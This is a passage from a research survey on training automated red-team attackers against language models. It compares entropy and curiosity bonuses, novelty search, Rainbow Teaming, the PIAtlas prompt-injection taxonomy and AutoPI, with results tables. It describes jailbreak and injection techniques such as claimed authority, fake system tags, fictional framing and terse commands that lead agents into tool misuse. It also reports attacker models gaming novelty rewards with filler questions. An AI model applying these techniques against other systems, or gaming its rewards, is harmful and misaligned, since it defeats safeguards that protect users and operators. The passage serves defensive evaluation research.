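The success rates are measured against the original defender, so they show how much the attacker learned, unaffected by the defender's own training. By the last update, at least one of the eight attacks written for each request succeeded. The narrower attacker was better when judged only by success.

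In two runs, variety first rose above its starting level, to 1.41 after one update and 1.66 after two, and fell only later as success climbed. Even then, most attacks remained distinguishable from one another. Nearly identical pairs grew from at most 5% of all pairs to between 13% and 21%.

Tava also sorted the successful attacks into seven families. *Hypothetical framing*, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, accounted for none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes. It made up 14% of successes over the first three updates and 63% over the last three. *Format transformation*, which asks for the forbidden content as a translation, a list or code, fell from 53% to 16% over the same period.

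The pooled figure of 63% combines runs that differed widely. Run 1 ended with one dominant family and Run 3 still drew regularly on four, yet both had the same diversity retention. Distance between texts is therefore a poor guide to how many techniques an attacker has. The family labels are also uncertain, because the same text encoder assigned them and nobody checked them by hand.

Part of the measured loss may come from length. The encoder tended to place long attacks closer together even before training, and by the last update the attacks were between 1.2 and 2.1 times as long as at the start. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, retention rose to about 0.7, and every confidence interval extended above 0.75. The intervals stayed below 1, so some narrowing remains, but the length-matched figures don't meet Tava's own test. Hypothetical framing became more common among short,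 medium and long attacks alike, so length doesn't explain the change in families.

The choice of when to stop training is another weakness. Tava stopped partly for budget reasons, after seeing that all three runs had fallen below the threshold. But retention fluctuated between updates, and in Run 1 it recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates. Stopping after a favourable measurement therefore makes the result look firmer than it is.

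The experiment also had no comparison runs that trained the same attacker with a different reward or against a fixed defender, so the results can't show how much of the narrowing came from the success-only reward, the changing defender, or the training procedure. They do show that an attacker can narrow while becoming far more effective.

### Slingshot's short commands

Rewarding more than success doesn't necessarily prevent repetition. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained Slingshot, a 7-billion-parameter attacker that could only converse, to talk a larger agent into using its tools in ways it would normally refuse. Slingshot's reward combined success with a score for how coherent its strategy was, and shrank if the agent refused or ended the conversation, or if the text became gibberish.

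Slingshot converged on short messages that read like commands to a computer, rather than the elaborate social engineering Nellessen and Kachman expected. Separate training runs produced variants of this style, including one that followed the command with a string of upbeat corporate phrases. The number of turns made little difference. An attacker allowed three messages peaked at 77.4% success during training, and one limited to a single message peaked at 73.1%. The single-message attacker was allowed more text, but it also settled on messages of about 70 tokens.

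On 41 difficult tasks that it had not trained on, Slingshot succeeded in 67.0% of attempts, compared with 1.7% for the same model before training. But allowing ten attempts per task raised the success rate only to 80.4%. This style of attack evidently worked poorly on some tasks, and repeating it did little to help.

The limits of a single attack style are clearer against models the attacker wasn't trained against. Slingshot's attacks carried over well to some of these, with a 56.0% success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Against GPT-5 Nano, however, it succeeded on only 3.1% of tasks in ten attempts, while the untrained model, prompted to act as an attacker, succeeded on 15.4%. Training made the attacker much stronger against the model it was trained against, but it also made it weaker against GPT-5 Nano, which resisted the style it used most.

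These targets are small or old by late-2026 standards, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The narrowing is more likely to carry over because it results from the reward rather than from a flaw peculiar to one target.

### Why more randomness does not bring back variety

An obvious remedy is to reward the attacker for being less predictable. *Entropy* measures this. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to each possible next token, the entropy is

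$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. An *entropy bonus* adds a reward for keeping entropy high.

*PISmith* uses such a bonus against strong defences, where most attacks fail at first. With few successes to learn from, ordinary GRPO converges on the wording of whichever attacks happened to work, and the attacker stops exploring before it finds a reliable attack. The standard KL penalty contains an entropy term, but it also pulls the attacker towards a general-purpose model that has not learned good attacks. PISmith therefore drops the penalty and keeps only the entropy term.

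The bonus applies only when entropy falls below a cap of 0.5, since too much randomness turns the attacks into gibberish. Its weight depends on $\bar r$, the average reward at the current step:

$$\beta(\bar r) = \begin{cases} 0.001 + 0.009\cdot\dfrac{0.5-\bar r}{0.5} & \text{if } \bar r < 0.5\\[4pt] 0.001 & \text{if } \bar r \ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

The weight starts at 0.01 when nothing works. Once half the attacks succeed, it has fallen to a tenth of that.

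The entropy bonus is very effective for finding a first successful attack. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injections, ordinary GRPO averaged a 5% success rate per attempt over 13 benchmarks. The full method, which combines the bonus with extra weight on rare successes, reached 87%, but only 9% without the bonus.

But the schedule relaxes just when an attacker has something worth repeating. The prompt for these benchmarks also limits the attacker to one technique, which is disguising the planted instruction as an update to the facts the user asked about. This left the attacker mostly wording to vary, so the results don't show whether the bonus would help an attacker move between techniques.

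Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied that question at Microsoft in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. Their method, AdvGRPO, rewards an attacker for harmful answers from the target and for the quality of its own prompts, and includes a KL penalty. The attackers still repeated themselves, almost always presenting the request as research for a thriller or crime novel.

To restore variety, Bullwinkel and colleagues tried a bonus modelled on PISmith's, applied to the first five tokens of each attack, where they expected the attacker to commit to a strategy. They also tried OPEFO, which rebalances each update so that entropy neither rises nor falls overall. They trained three otherwise identical attackers against GPT-4.1 and sampled eight attacks per request.

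| | No entropy control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Word overlap between attacks (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance between attacks (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

OPEFO changed very little. The entropy bonus made the wording noticeably more varied but lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points. When Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks, they found that the novel had sometimes become a documentary, a screenplay or a training course, but each was still a harmless-sounding fictional or professional setting for the same request. Raising the bonus's maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15 didn't solve the problem either, because entropy rose sharply and the text became incoherent.

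The arithmetic of entropy explains why wording changes first. If each attack uses one technique, the entropy of the whole text splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{technique}) + H(\text{text} \mid \text{technique})$$

The first part is uncertainty about which technique the attacker will use, and the second is uncertainty about how it will word the attack. Suppose an attacker always uses the same technique but has 20 places in its message where either of two synonyms would do. Choosing at random in each place gives over a million different messages and adds 20 bits of entropy, while choosing at random between two techniques adds one bit. The attacker therefore earns twenty times the bonus by varying synonyms, and doing so doesn't lower its success rate, whereas a second technique usually works less well than the first.

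GRPO does not push the attacker toward variety, since a group of eight equally successful crime-novel attacks gives it no learning signal. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that variety needs a reward defined over strategies instead of tokens. They suggest rewarding the attacker for strategies unlike those in its earlier attacks or in the rest of the group, but did not test this.

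## Do curiosity bonuses produce new attacks or new wordings?

A *curiosity bonus* gives an attack more reward the less it resembles the attacker's earlier ones. An entropy bonus does not depend on this history, so an attacker that chooses at random among five old attacks gets as much from it as one that chooses among five new ones. Curiosity bonuses reliably change an attacker's wording and often its subject matter, but there is much less evidence that they lead it to new techniques.

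### Curiosity in reinforcement learning

Curiosity bonuses began as a way to make agents explore when ordinary rewards are rare. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original version, from 1991, rewarded an agent for wrongly predicting what it would observe next, because its predictions are worst in unfamiliar places. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how this soon failed in environments with random events. A television showing static never becomes predictable, so the agent can collect reward indefinitely by watching it. Schmidhuber addressed this *noisy TV problem* by rewarding a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself.

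Interest in curiosity revived in 2017, and the problem returned. In 2018, researchers gave an agent a remote control for a noisy television and showed that a newer form of curiosity failed when the agent could produce the noise itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one response, *random network distillation*. The agent trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The imitation is poor for unfamiliar observations and improves as they recur, so its error can measure novelty.

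Language-model attackers allow a more direct method. Trainers can store every attack and compare each new one with the store.

### The first curiosity-driven attacker

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, used this method to train a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. If $x$ is an attack and $y$ is the target's reply, the attacker's full reward is

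$$R(y) \;-\; \beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} \;-\; \lambda_E\log\pi(x) \;+\; \lambda_W B_W(x) \;+\; \lambda_S B_S(x) \;+\; G(x)$$

| Term | What it rewards | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Success, $R(y)$ | A reply that a classifier rates as probably toxic | 1 |
| KL penalty | Staying close to the starting model | 0.001 |
| Entropy bonus | Text that the attacker was unlikely to write | 0.01 |
| Word novelty, $B_W$ | Sharing few words and phrases with earlier attacks | 1 |
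| Embedding novelty, $B_S$ | Differing in meaning from earlier attacks | 1 |
| Gibberish penalty, $G(x)$ | Text that a detector rates as unlikely to be gibberish | 1 |

The word-novelty term uses BLEU, a score that counts how many short word sequences a text shares with a set of reference texts. Here the references are all the attacker's earlier attacks, and the score counts against the new one. An exact copy of an old attack therefore loses at least as much on this term as a fully toxic reply earns. The embedding term does the same for meaning, by averaging the similarity between the new attack's embedding $\phi(x)$ and those of all attacks in the history $H$:

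$$B_S(x) = -\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x' \in H} \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big)$$

Hong and colleagues first attacked a GPT-2 model that continued film reviews. The curious attacker drew toxic text about as often as one trained by plain reinforcement learning, but its prompts were far more varied. The researchers then attacked two instruction-following models, one of them Dolly-v2-7B, and added the gibberish penalty so that the prompts would look like something a user might type. Against these models, the curious attacker also drew toxic replies more often than the plain one. Hong and colleagues suggest that these models were harder to attack, so exploration helped the attacker find prompts that worked at all.

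In separate tests of the terms on the film-review task, the entropy bonus slightly increased the spread of embeddings but had no effect on word overlap, while the word-novelty term increased the spread and reduced the overlap. Sampling at a much higher temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, produced less variety than the full reward.

These comparisons measured variety by word overlap and embedding distance, the two things the bonus rewards. The attacks themselves are less encouraging. Of the nine examples Hong and colleagues print for Dolly, five concern sex and five break off mid-sentence. They note that Dolly tended to continue unfinished text instead of answering it, and that the attacker sometimes exploited this. A thousand different unfinished sentences would score well on both novelty terms, even though they all rely on the same weakness.

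The most striking result came from Llama 2's chat model, which had produced no toxic replies on an existing set of test prompts. The attacker trained with a curiosity bonus found 196 prompts whose replies a classifier marked as toxic. But the four examples in the main text look like mistakes by the classifier. Two of the replies, for instance, are wrong and rather pompous but not abusive. When asked for the best time it had ever had playing college football, the model answered that the sport was neither real nor safe, and the classifier put the probability of toxicity at 51%. The other reply, which said that a child cannot do anything for a parent, scored 85%.

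In a small pilot study, sixteen people tried to provoke the same model, and none of their 100 prompts drew a reply that scored above 50%. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that automated red teaming is strong. It may equally show that people trying to provoke real abuse don't think to ask about college football. A novelty bonus widens the search, making it more likely to find both weaknesses in the target and errors in the judge.

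Hong's two novelty terms are still in use. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) adopts both, but compares each successful attack only with earlier successes.

### Success as a threshold

Hong's reward keeps growing as the target's reply becomes more toxic. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, argue that a red team has little reason to prefer a reply that scores 0.96 to one that scores 0.83, especially since the classifier is imperfect. They therefore ask only that the average score reach a threshold $d$, and let the attacker use its remaining freedom to increase novelty. Leaving out the smaller terms, the objective is

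$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; \mathbb{E}[\text{novelty}(x)] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[R(y)] - d\big)$$

During training, the weight $\lambda$ rises while the average is below the threshold and falls once it is above, so researchers also don't have to guess a fixed weight for success. When Zhao and colleagues attacked Llama chat models using Hong's method with its standard weights, the attacker kept its variety but its success rate dropped sharply.

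Zhao and colleagues' second change is to compare each attack with only its 16 nearest neighbours in the history, because an average over a long history barely penalises repetition. Suppose an attacker has written 10,000 attacks and then finds one whose similarity to each of them is only 0.1. Repeating that attack 100 times raises its average similarity to the history only from 0.10 to 0.11, so the attacker can keep earning nearly the full embedding bonus. With the change, all the nearest neighbours are identical to the attack after 16 copies, and the embedding bonus is at its lowest.

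The experiment tested the methods on an instruction-following version of GPT-2, with settings adjusted so that attackers with similar success rates could be compared. In the table, higher figures mean more variety. The Vendi score estimates how many effectively different attacks a set contains.

| Attacker | Attack success rate | Word variety | Embedding distance | Vendi score (embeddings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
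| Plain reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| Hong's method, high success | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, high success | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.110 |
| Hong's method, medium success | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, medium success | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.123 |
| Hong's method, low success | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, low success | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

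DiveR-CT scores best on every measure at every level of success. But most of the gain in embedding distance over plain reinforcement learning comes from simply having a novelty bonus, and DiveR-CT's further gain at high success rates is smaller than the variation between runs. Accepting a success rate of 48.5% instead of 86.9% also adds very little distance.

In one ablation by Zhao and colleagues, the results closely followed the reward. When they went back to averaging over the whole history, average embedding distance, the only measure of variety in the reward, rose from 0.39 to 0.41, while the other measures fell.

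The threshold also seems to make the attacker less likely to exploit one classifier's quirks, because it doesn't have to push the score as high as possible. When Zhao and colleagues rescored the attacks with a second classifier not used in training, plain reinforcement learning lost much of its apparent success. DiveR-CT lost less than the other methods did at similar success rates.

DiveR-CT's prompts often asked for humour, satire, witty jokes or sarcasm. Zhao and colleagues describe these tactics as more persuasive than those the older methods found. They could also be four wordings of one technique, presenting offensive material as comedy.

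### Separate rewards for goal and style

Beutel and colleagues assign the attacker's subjects rather than relying on it to vary them. A language model first writes a long list of goals, each with an instruction for the attacker and a yes-or-no question for the judge. The attacker then receives one goal at a time, together with an example attack that is unlikely to work, and at least part of its reward for success depends on achieving that goal. This discourages it from settling on one subject, because the next goal will be about something else.

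The attacks still varied too little in style. Beutel and colleagues found that their attackers would ask for a satirical article about one forbidden subject, then ask for the same about the next. They therefore had the attacker make five attempts at each goal during training, showed it its earlier attempts, and rewarded it for making each new attempt differ from the most similar earlier one.

Ordinary embeddings mix style with subject. Suppose an embedding had just two coordinates, the first for subject and the second for style. Two satirical articles on opposite subjects might have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is −0.28, so they look very different, but removing the subject coordinate makes the two embeddings identical.

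Beutel and colleagues do this with real embeddings. They find the directions spanned by the embeddings of the example attacks for different goals, and subtract whatever part of an attack lies along those directions:

$$\phi_{\text{style}}(x) = \phi(x) - \phi(x)P$$

Here $P$ is the matrix that projects an embedding onto the goal directions. Besides technique, the remainder can include tone, length, language and anything else that does not vary with the goal.

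The full reward multiplies four factors: success, similarity to the example attack (on the first attempt), difference in style from previous attempts (on later ones), and brevity. Hong's reward is a sum, so an attacker can make up for failure with novelty, whereas a product is close to zero whenever the success factor is. The reward includes brevity partly because Beutel and colleagues found that attackers could easily increase their measured diversity by adding arbitrary text.

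They tested the method on jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo, and included Hong's method as a baseline. Higher figures again mean more variety.

| Attacker | Attack success rate | Overall variety | Style variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Hong's curiosity bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goal-specific rewards, single attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
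| Several attempts, overall novelty | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Several attempts, style novelty | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The curiosity bonus quadrupled both measures of variety compared with plain reinforcement learning, but Beutel and colleagues found the resulting attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye" when they read them. Success rates also had a spread of 42 percentage points across three runs.

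Beutel and colleagues' own method had a different problem, because its attackers largely learned to trigger OpenAI's moderation tool and ignore their assigned goals. Half of the success reward came from that tool, and the success rates in the table count any reply it flagged. When the researchers checked whether the reply achieved the assigned goal, the success rate was 15% for the attacker trained on single attempts and 3% for the two trained on several.

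For indirect prompt injections, success was judged only by a question specific to each goal, so an attack that ignored its goal earned no reward. The attacker rewarded for style novelty succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 32% for the version trained on single attempts and 2% for the untrained attacker. Its style variety was 0.62, compared with 0.56 for the single-attempt version, a difference well within the variation between runs. The difference was easier to see in the attacks themselves. The single-attempt attacker produced nearly the same text each time and stayed close to the example it had received, while the attacker rewarded for style novelty rewrote its text with each attempt.

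The style bonus compares an attempt only with earlier attempts at the same goal, so an attacker could earn it by learning one sequence of five styles and repeating that sequence for every goal.

### How attackers game the bonus

Two harmless sentences show what text-based bonuses miss:

- Grandma said we could have biscuits before dinner.
- The head gardener already approved picking these tulips.

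Both sentences claim that someone in authority has given permission. They share no words, and an embedding would probably place one near food and the other near gardens. A novelty bonus would treat the second as a new attack. The question "Grandma, could we have biscuits before dinner?" uses only words from the first sentence, so its word novelty is close to zero, yet it asks for permission instead of claiming to have it. He and colleagues point out that in prompt injections, details such as email addresses and account numbers can likewise dominate the similarity between whole texts.

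An attacker can earn novelty bonuses without changing technique. Suppose a successful attack earns a reward of 1 and a new wording earns a bonus of 0.5, whichever technique it uses. If the attacker's usual technique works 90% of the time and an alternative works 80% of the time, the expected rewards are 1.4 and 1.3, so the attacker does best to keep rewording its usual technique.

In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that without a novelty bonus, their prompt-injection attacker, RL-Hammer, settled on one fixed wrapper of text for every instruction it had to plant. They noted that an adversary could reuse the wrapper without the trained model. They then trained new attackers with various bonuses and measured how similar their attacks were. Lower figures now mean more variety, and the last measure is a rating by GPT-4o-mini.

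| Novelty bonus | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | Similarity rated by a model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Low word overlap | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Low embedding similarity | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Low similarity rated by a model | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| Low word overlap and embedding similarity | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

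When Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they found the same underlying strategy with every bonus, although each bonus had worked according to the metrics and had hardly affected the success rate. The attacker with the word-overlap bonus had changed its wording and switched letters between upper and lower case. Its attacks had almost no word sequences in common, but their embeddings were more alike than before. The attacker with the embedding bonus began each message with an unrelated question, such as one about the sock-wearing habits of ancient people, and then gave the same instruction each time.

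The unrelated questions are the language-model version of the noisy television with a remote control, because the attacker can generate an endless supply of different ones without discovering anything about the target. They also misled the model that rated similarity, whose score fell from 0.96 to 0.01 for the attacker with the embedding bonus, although that attacker had never trained against it. Asking a language model whether two attacks differ is therefore a safeguard only if the model can tell a new technique from a new opening line.

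A validity check wouldn't help either, because anyone who can plant an instruction can also plant a question before it. Beutel and colleagues' length penalty would discourage the added questions but not changes in letter case, which add no length.

Wen and colleagues did find real variety between training runs. Runs that differed only in their random starting conditions sometimes settled on different strategies. For example, one attacker was polite and deferential, and another was commanding. A developer could train several attackers and pool their attacks, but this multiplies the training required and may not add variety. Slingshot's separate runs mostly produced variants of a single style.

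### Mixed results from a general-purpose attacker

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent evidence on both sides. The NVIDIA team trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to attack other models with any goal described in ordinary language. The attacker that did best on a validation set succeeded in 85% of attempts at the kinds of goals it had trained on, compared with 34% for the untrained model. On new kinds of goals, it succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the untrained model.

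They then added a diversity term that rewarded the attacker for writing text unlike a set of reference attacks, which the untrained model had written before training began. In one setting, this slightly lowered success on familiar goals but raised it on new ones, and the successful attacks became more varied than even the untrained model's. In the setting that had worked best without the term, training collapsed and the attacker succeeded at almost nothing.

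The two settings differed in the target, the judge and the length of training, and Padmakumar and colleagues ran each only once, so their results can't show which difference mattered. They gave the diversity term the same weight as the success term and suggest that more tuning might have prevented the collapse. Hong and colleagues had also warned that novelty rewards can dominate the objective unless they are weighted carefully.

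The term's design may be part of the problem. The reference attacks never change, so the attacker can satisfy the term by finding one message unlike all of them and repeating it. The term also pushes the attacker away from its starting model, while a KL penalty pulls it back. Even in the successful run, the measured variety was hard to see in the attacks themselves. Padmakumar and colleagues expected more creative attacks but could not identify any new features when they read them.

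When Padmakumar and colleagues left out the term, trained attackers were slightly less varied on average than the untrained model, but the more successful trained attackers also tended to have more varied successes. This complicates the usual picture of a trade-off between success and variety. In Tava's experiment, variety fell as success rose, but the two results are compatible because the experiments differed. Tava followed individual attackers through training and gave them no list of strategies, whereas Padmakumar and colleagues compared finished attackers whose prompts named a specific task and a way to disguise it.

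Those prompts probably account for much of the variety. A larger language model had written 100 example tasks and 20 disguises for each goal, and the trained attackers tended to use whichever ones they received. An attacker that could make more of the disguises work would have a higher success rate and a wider range of successful attacks. This kind of variety needs no novelty bonus and is harder to fake by rewording an attack, but it is limited to the list, and the attackers received no extra reward for finding new disguises.

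## What do novelty search and archives of attack types find?

A curiosity bonus is added to a reward for success. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, dropped that reward. Their method, *novelty search*, comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats. Novelty search instead copies the candidates that behave least like earlier ones, even if they are no closer to solving the problem.

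### Searching without a goal

Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The obvious score, how close the robot finishes to the exit, favours robots that drive into a dead end right beside it. To reach the exit, these robots must first move away from it, which lowers their score. Lehman and Stanley call such problems *deceptive*.

Novelty search ignores the exit and compares the place where each robot stops with the places where others stopped:

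$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$ are the nearest neighbours of behaviour $x$, drawn from the current population and an archive of behaviours that were new when they first appeared. Suppose earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor, and $k$ is 2. A new robot scores 0.5 if it stops at 2 metres and 4.5 if it stops at 7 metres. Once several robots have reached the dead end, stopping there scores almost zero, so the search favours robots that stop elsewhere. Novelty search found the exit in significantly fewer trials than the search that rewarded closeness to it.

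Attackers face similar dead ends. An attacker that always presents its request as research for a crime novel will do worse at first if it tries something else, so a reward for success discourages it from trying other approaches, while a reward for novelty would encourage it to.

Lehman and Stanley argued that such a search usually won't wander forever, because the problem limits what can happen. A robot can stop only inside the maze, and thousands of different networks that bring it to the same place count as one behaviour.

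Conversation puts almost no limits on a search for novelty. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), which surveys how people construct prompt injections, estimates that there are about $10^{250}$ possible texts of 50 tokens, and a chatbot will give some answer to nearly all of them. An attacker rewarded only for novelty could keep collecting new but harmless texts, such as recipes and poems, without ever attempting an attack.

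Deciding what should count as an attack's behaviour is also hard. If the behaviour is the target's response, a thousand rewordings that draw the same refusal count as one attack, which is better than comparing texts. But two different techniques that make an agent send the same email also count as one. To tell them apart, the search needs a description of how each attack works.

### Rainbow Teaming

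*MAP-Elites*, a method from 2015, uses such descriptions and still rewards success. It divides the possible solutions into a grid and keeps the best one found for each cell. A solution competes only with others in its cell, so a weak solution of an unusual kind can survive and be used to build later ones. Researchers call this approach *quality-diversity search*.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied it to jailbreaks, using a grid with ten kinds of risk on one axis and ten attack styles on the other. For a two-by-two example, suppose a target model must never reveal how a detective novel ends and never insult a user's cooking. Each cell holds one prompt and a number, which is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the target's reply breaks the rule.

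| | Role play | Claimed authority |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing the ending | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Insulting the cooking | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Each round has five steps:

1. The program picks a prompt from the grid at random. Suppose it picks the one at the top left, which asks for a bedtime story in which a retired inspector remembers the case.
2. It picks a different cell to improve, favouring cells with low scores. The bottom right is the likeliest.
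3. A language model called the *mutator* rewrites the prompt once for each axis. Changing the risk gives a bedtime story in which a critic reviews the user's soup. Changing the style then gives a message from someone who claims to run a cookery school and to have approved harsh reviews.
4. If the new prompt shares too many word sequences with the original, the program discards it.
5. The target answers the new prompt, and a judge compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. Whichever prompt drew the worse answer keeps the cell.

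The bedtime story has now helped produce an attack with a different subject and a different style. Samvelyan and colleagues call such prompts *stepping stones*, a term Lehman and Stanley also used. They tested two variants without this kind of reuse, and both did worse than the full method. One variant wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other rewrote prompts only within their own cells.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the grid worked against small chat models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, and 98% worked against two other small models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These targets are now very old. The percentages also cover only the prompts kept after a long search, so they don't measure the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

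A grid doesn't guarantee variety, because one prompt can fit several cells. For example, a prompt in which the user plays a police chief is both a role play and a claim of authority. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the word-overlap filter in step 4, the success rate rose to 99%, but the search reused effective prompts across many cells, and average word overlap between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

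The style labels are uncertain too, because Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first and relies on the mutator to follow instructions, whereas ordinary MAP-Elites examines each new solution to decide where it belongs. Samvelyan and colleagues had good reasons to choose the cell first, since a classifier can make mistakes and an undirected mutator may neglect whole categories. But a prompt in the "role play" column could still work for some reason other than role play.

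The choice of axes has an even larger effect. Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts that get help with cyberattacks, using a grid with ten stages of an attack on one axis and ten ranges of prompt length on the other. The search can keep a short and a long version of the same trick, but if two different tricks fall in the same length range and concern the same stage, it keeps only the stronger one. An automatic judge marked every prompt in the finished grids as successful, while human experts agreed on 80% to 94% of them, depending on the target. A full grid therefore shows only that the search found a prompt the judge accepted in every category its designers chose.

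### The PIAtlas taxonomy

Rainbow Teaming's designers chose their own categories, so its results are hard to compare with those of other attackers. Damianakis and Psounis created PIAtlas as a common taxonomy for prompt injections. It sorts injections by how an attacker constructs the text, and leaves out the attacker's goal and where the text goes. It has six classes, each based on something an attacker can change while making the same request. The version they used for AutoPI divides these into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

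| Class | What changes | Example | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Presenting it as a step in the user's task | 7 | 26 |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Imitating the format of a system notice | 5 | 14 |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read it | Writing it in code or another language | 8 | 29 |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claiming authority or urgency | 7 | 32 |
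| Scenario framing | The situation | Setting it inside a story or game | 4 | 13 |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply | Dictating how the reply must begin | 3 | 18 |

The kettle seller is using social engineering if they write in ordinary prose on their web page that the agent's operator has approved a recommendation, and structural spoofing if they put the same claim in a fake system tag. One injection can also use several techniques.

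With a fixed list of techniques, *coverage* is easy to define as the share that an attacker uses successfully at least once. RL-Hammer's attackers earned novelty bonuses by changing letter case or adding an unrelated question, but neither change makes an old technique count as a new one under this measure.

Coverage has its own weaknesses. It counts one lucky success as much as a hundred reliable ones. It also credits an injection that combines five techniques with all five, even if only one of them influenced the target.

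### AutoPI's sweep

AutoPI involves no training. Instead, an ordinary language model writes the injections from instructions, and the search has three stages:

1. **Seed.** AutoPI first tries a fixed injection. On the benchmark AgentDojo, this is the benchmark's own template, which presents the attacker's request as an important message from the user.
2. **Sweep.** For each of the 132 sub-techniques, the model receives a definition and usually an example, and writes one short injection for the scenario.
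3. **Rework.** A judge reads the record of each failed run and says what went wrong, for example that the agent treated the text as data. The model then writes up to three new versions using the same sub-technique.

This comes to at most $1 + 132 + 3 \times 132 = 529$ attempts per scenario. AutoPI normally stops at the first success.

Damianakis and Psounis compared it with three other attackers on AgentDojo, which simulates agents for banking, travel, office work and workplace chat. Climbing the Hill trains an attacker by reinforcement learning against increasingly resistant targets, PIMiner builds a library of strategies in advance, and AutoDojo uses a language model to refine its injections. All were tested against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. The success rates in the table are the percentages of scenarios each attacker broke with roughly equal computing budgets, though AutoDojo used about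 three times its budget. For the three other attackers, the coverage figures come from longer runs.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 10.4% | 5 | 5 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% (without the office suite) | 21 | 38 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |
| AutoPI, reworking the template only | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
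| AutoPI, sweep without rework | 24.4% | 26 | 54 |
| AutoPI, full search | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |

AutoPI's full search covered 91% of the techniques, while its three rivals each covered at most 65%. Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios, but over 99% of its successful injections claimed authority and 95% argued that the agent had an obligation. The taxonomy shows the narrowing that a reward for success encourages.

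The same trade-off appears within AutoPI. With 529 attempts per scenario, reworking the template broke 67.0% of scenarios using 20 techniques, while the full search broke 42.9% using 31. Reworking the template would suit a developer who wants to know how easily the agent breaks, while the full search would suit one who wants varied examples to train against.

AutoPI writes its attacks from PIAtlas, and Damianakis and Psounis then score them with PIAtlas, which risks circularity. To reduce this risk, they had Claude Opus 5.5 label every attacker's injections three times, seeing only the text, and counted a technique if at least two of the three labellings included it. They also compared equal numbers of successes, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique. With 98 successes each, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the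 Hill 16.5.

AutoPI still leads, but only narrowly over PIMiner. PIMiner combines several techniques in each injection, so a small sample of its injections covers many, while AutoPI's shorter injections keep adding techniques as the sample grows. Embedding distance, which doesn't depend on the taxonomy, gives a mixed result. Across all scenarios, PIMiner matched AutoPI with one text encoder and beat it with another, but AutoPI led with both encoders on scenarios that the fixed template had not already broken.

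The labels also show that a model doesn't always write the kind of attack it was asked for. Of the successful injections in AutoPI's sweep, 78% contained the requested technique. Rainbow Teaming relied on a much older model to follow similar instructions, so its style labels may have been wrong at least as often.

AutoPI had no success with 54 of the sub-techniques, but some may still work, because a search that stops at its first success never reaches the later entries on the list. Fragmented text and emotional appeals, for example, never worked for AutoPI but did for at least one rival.

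### Claude Haiku 5.5

The same attackers had far less success against Claude Haiku 5.5. Damianakis and Psounis used 97 AgentDojo scenarios, or 57 for AutoDojo, which doesn't support the office suite.

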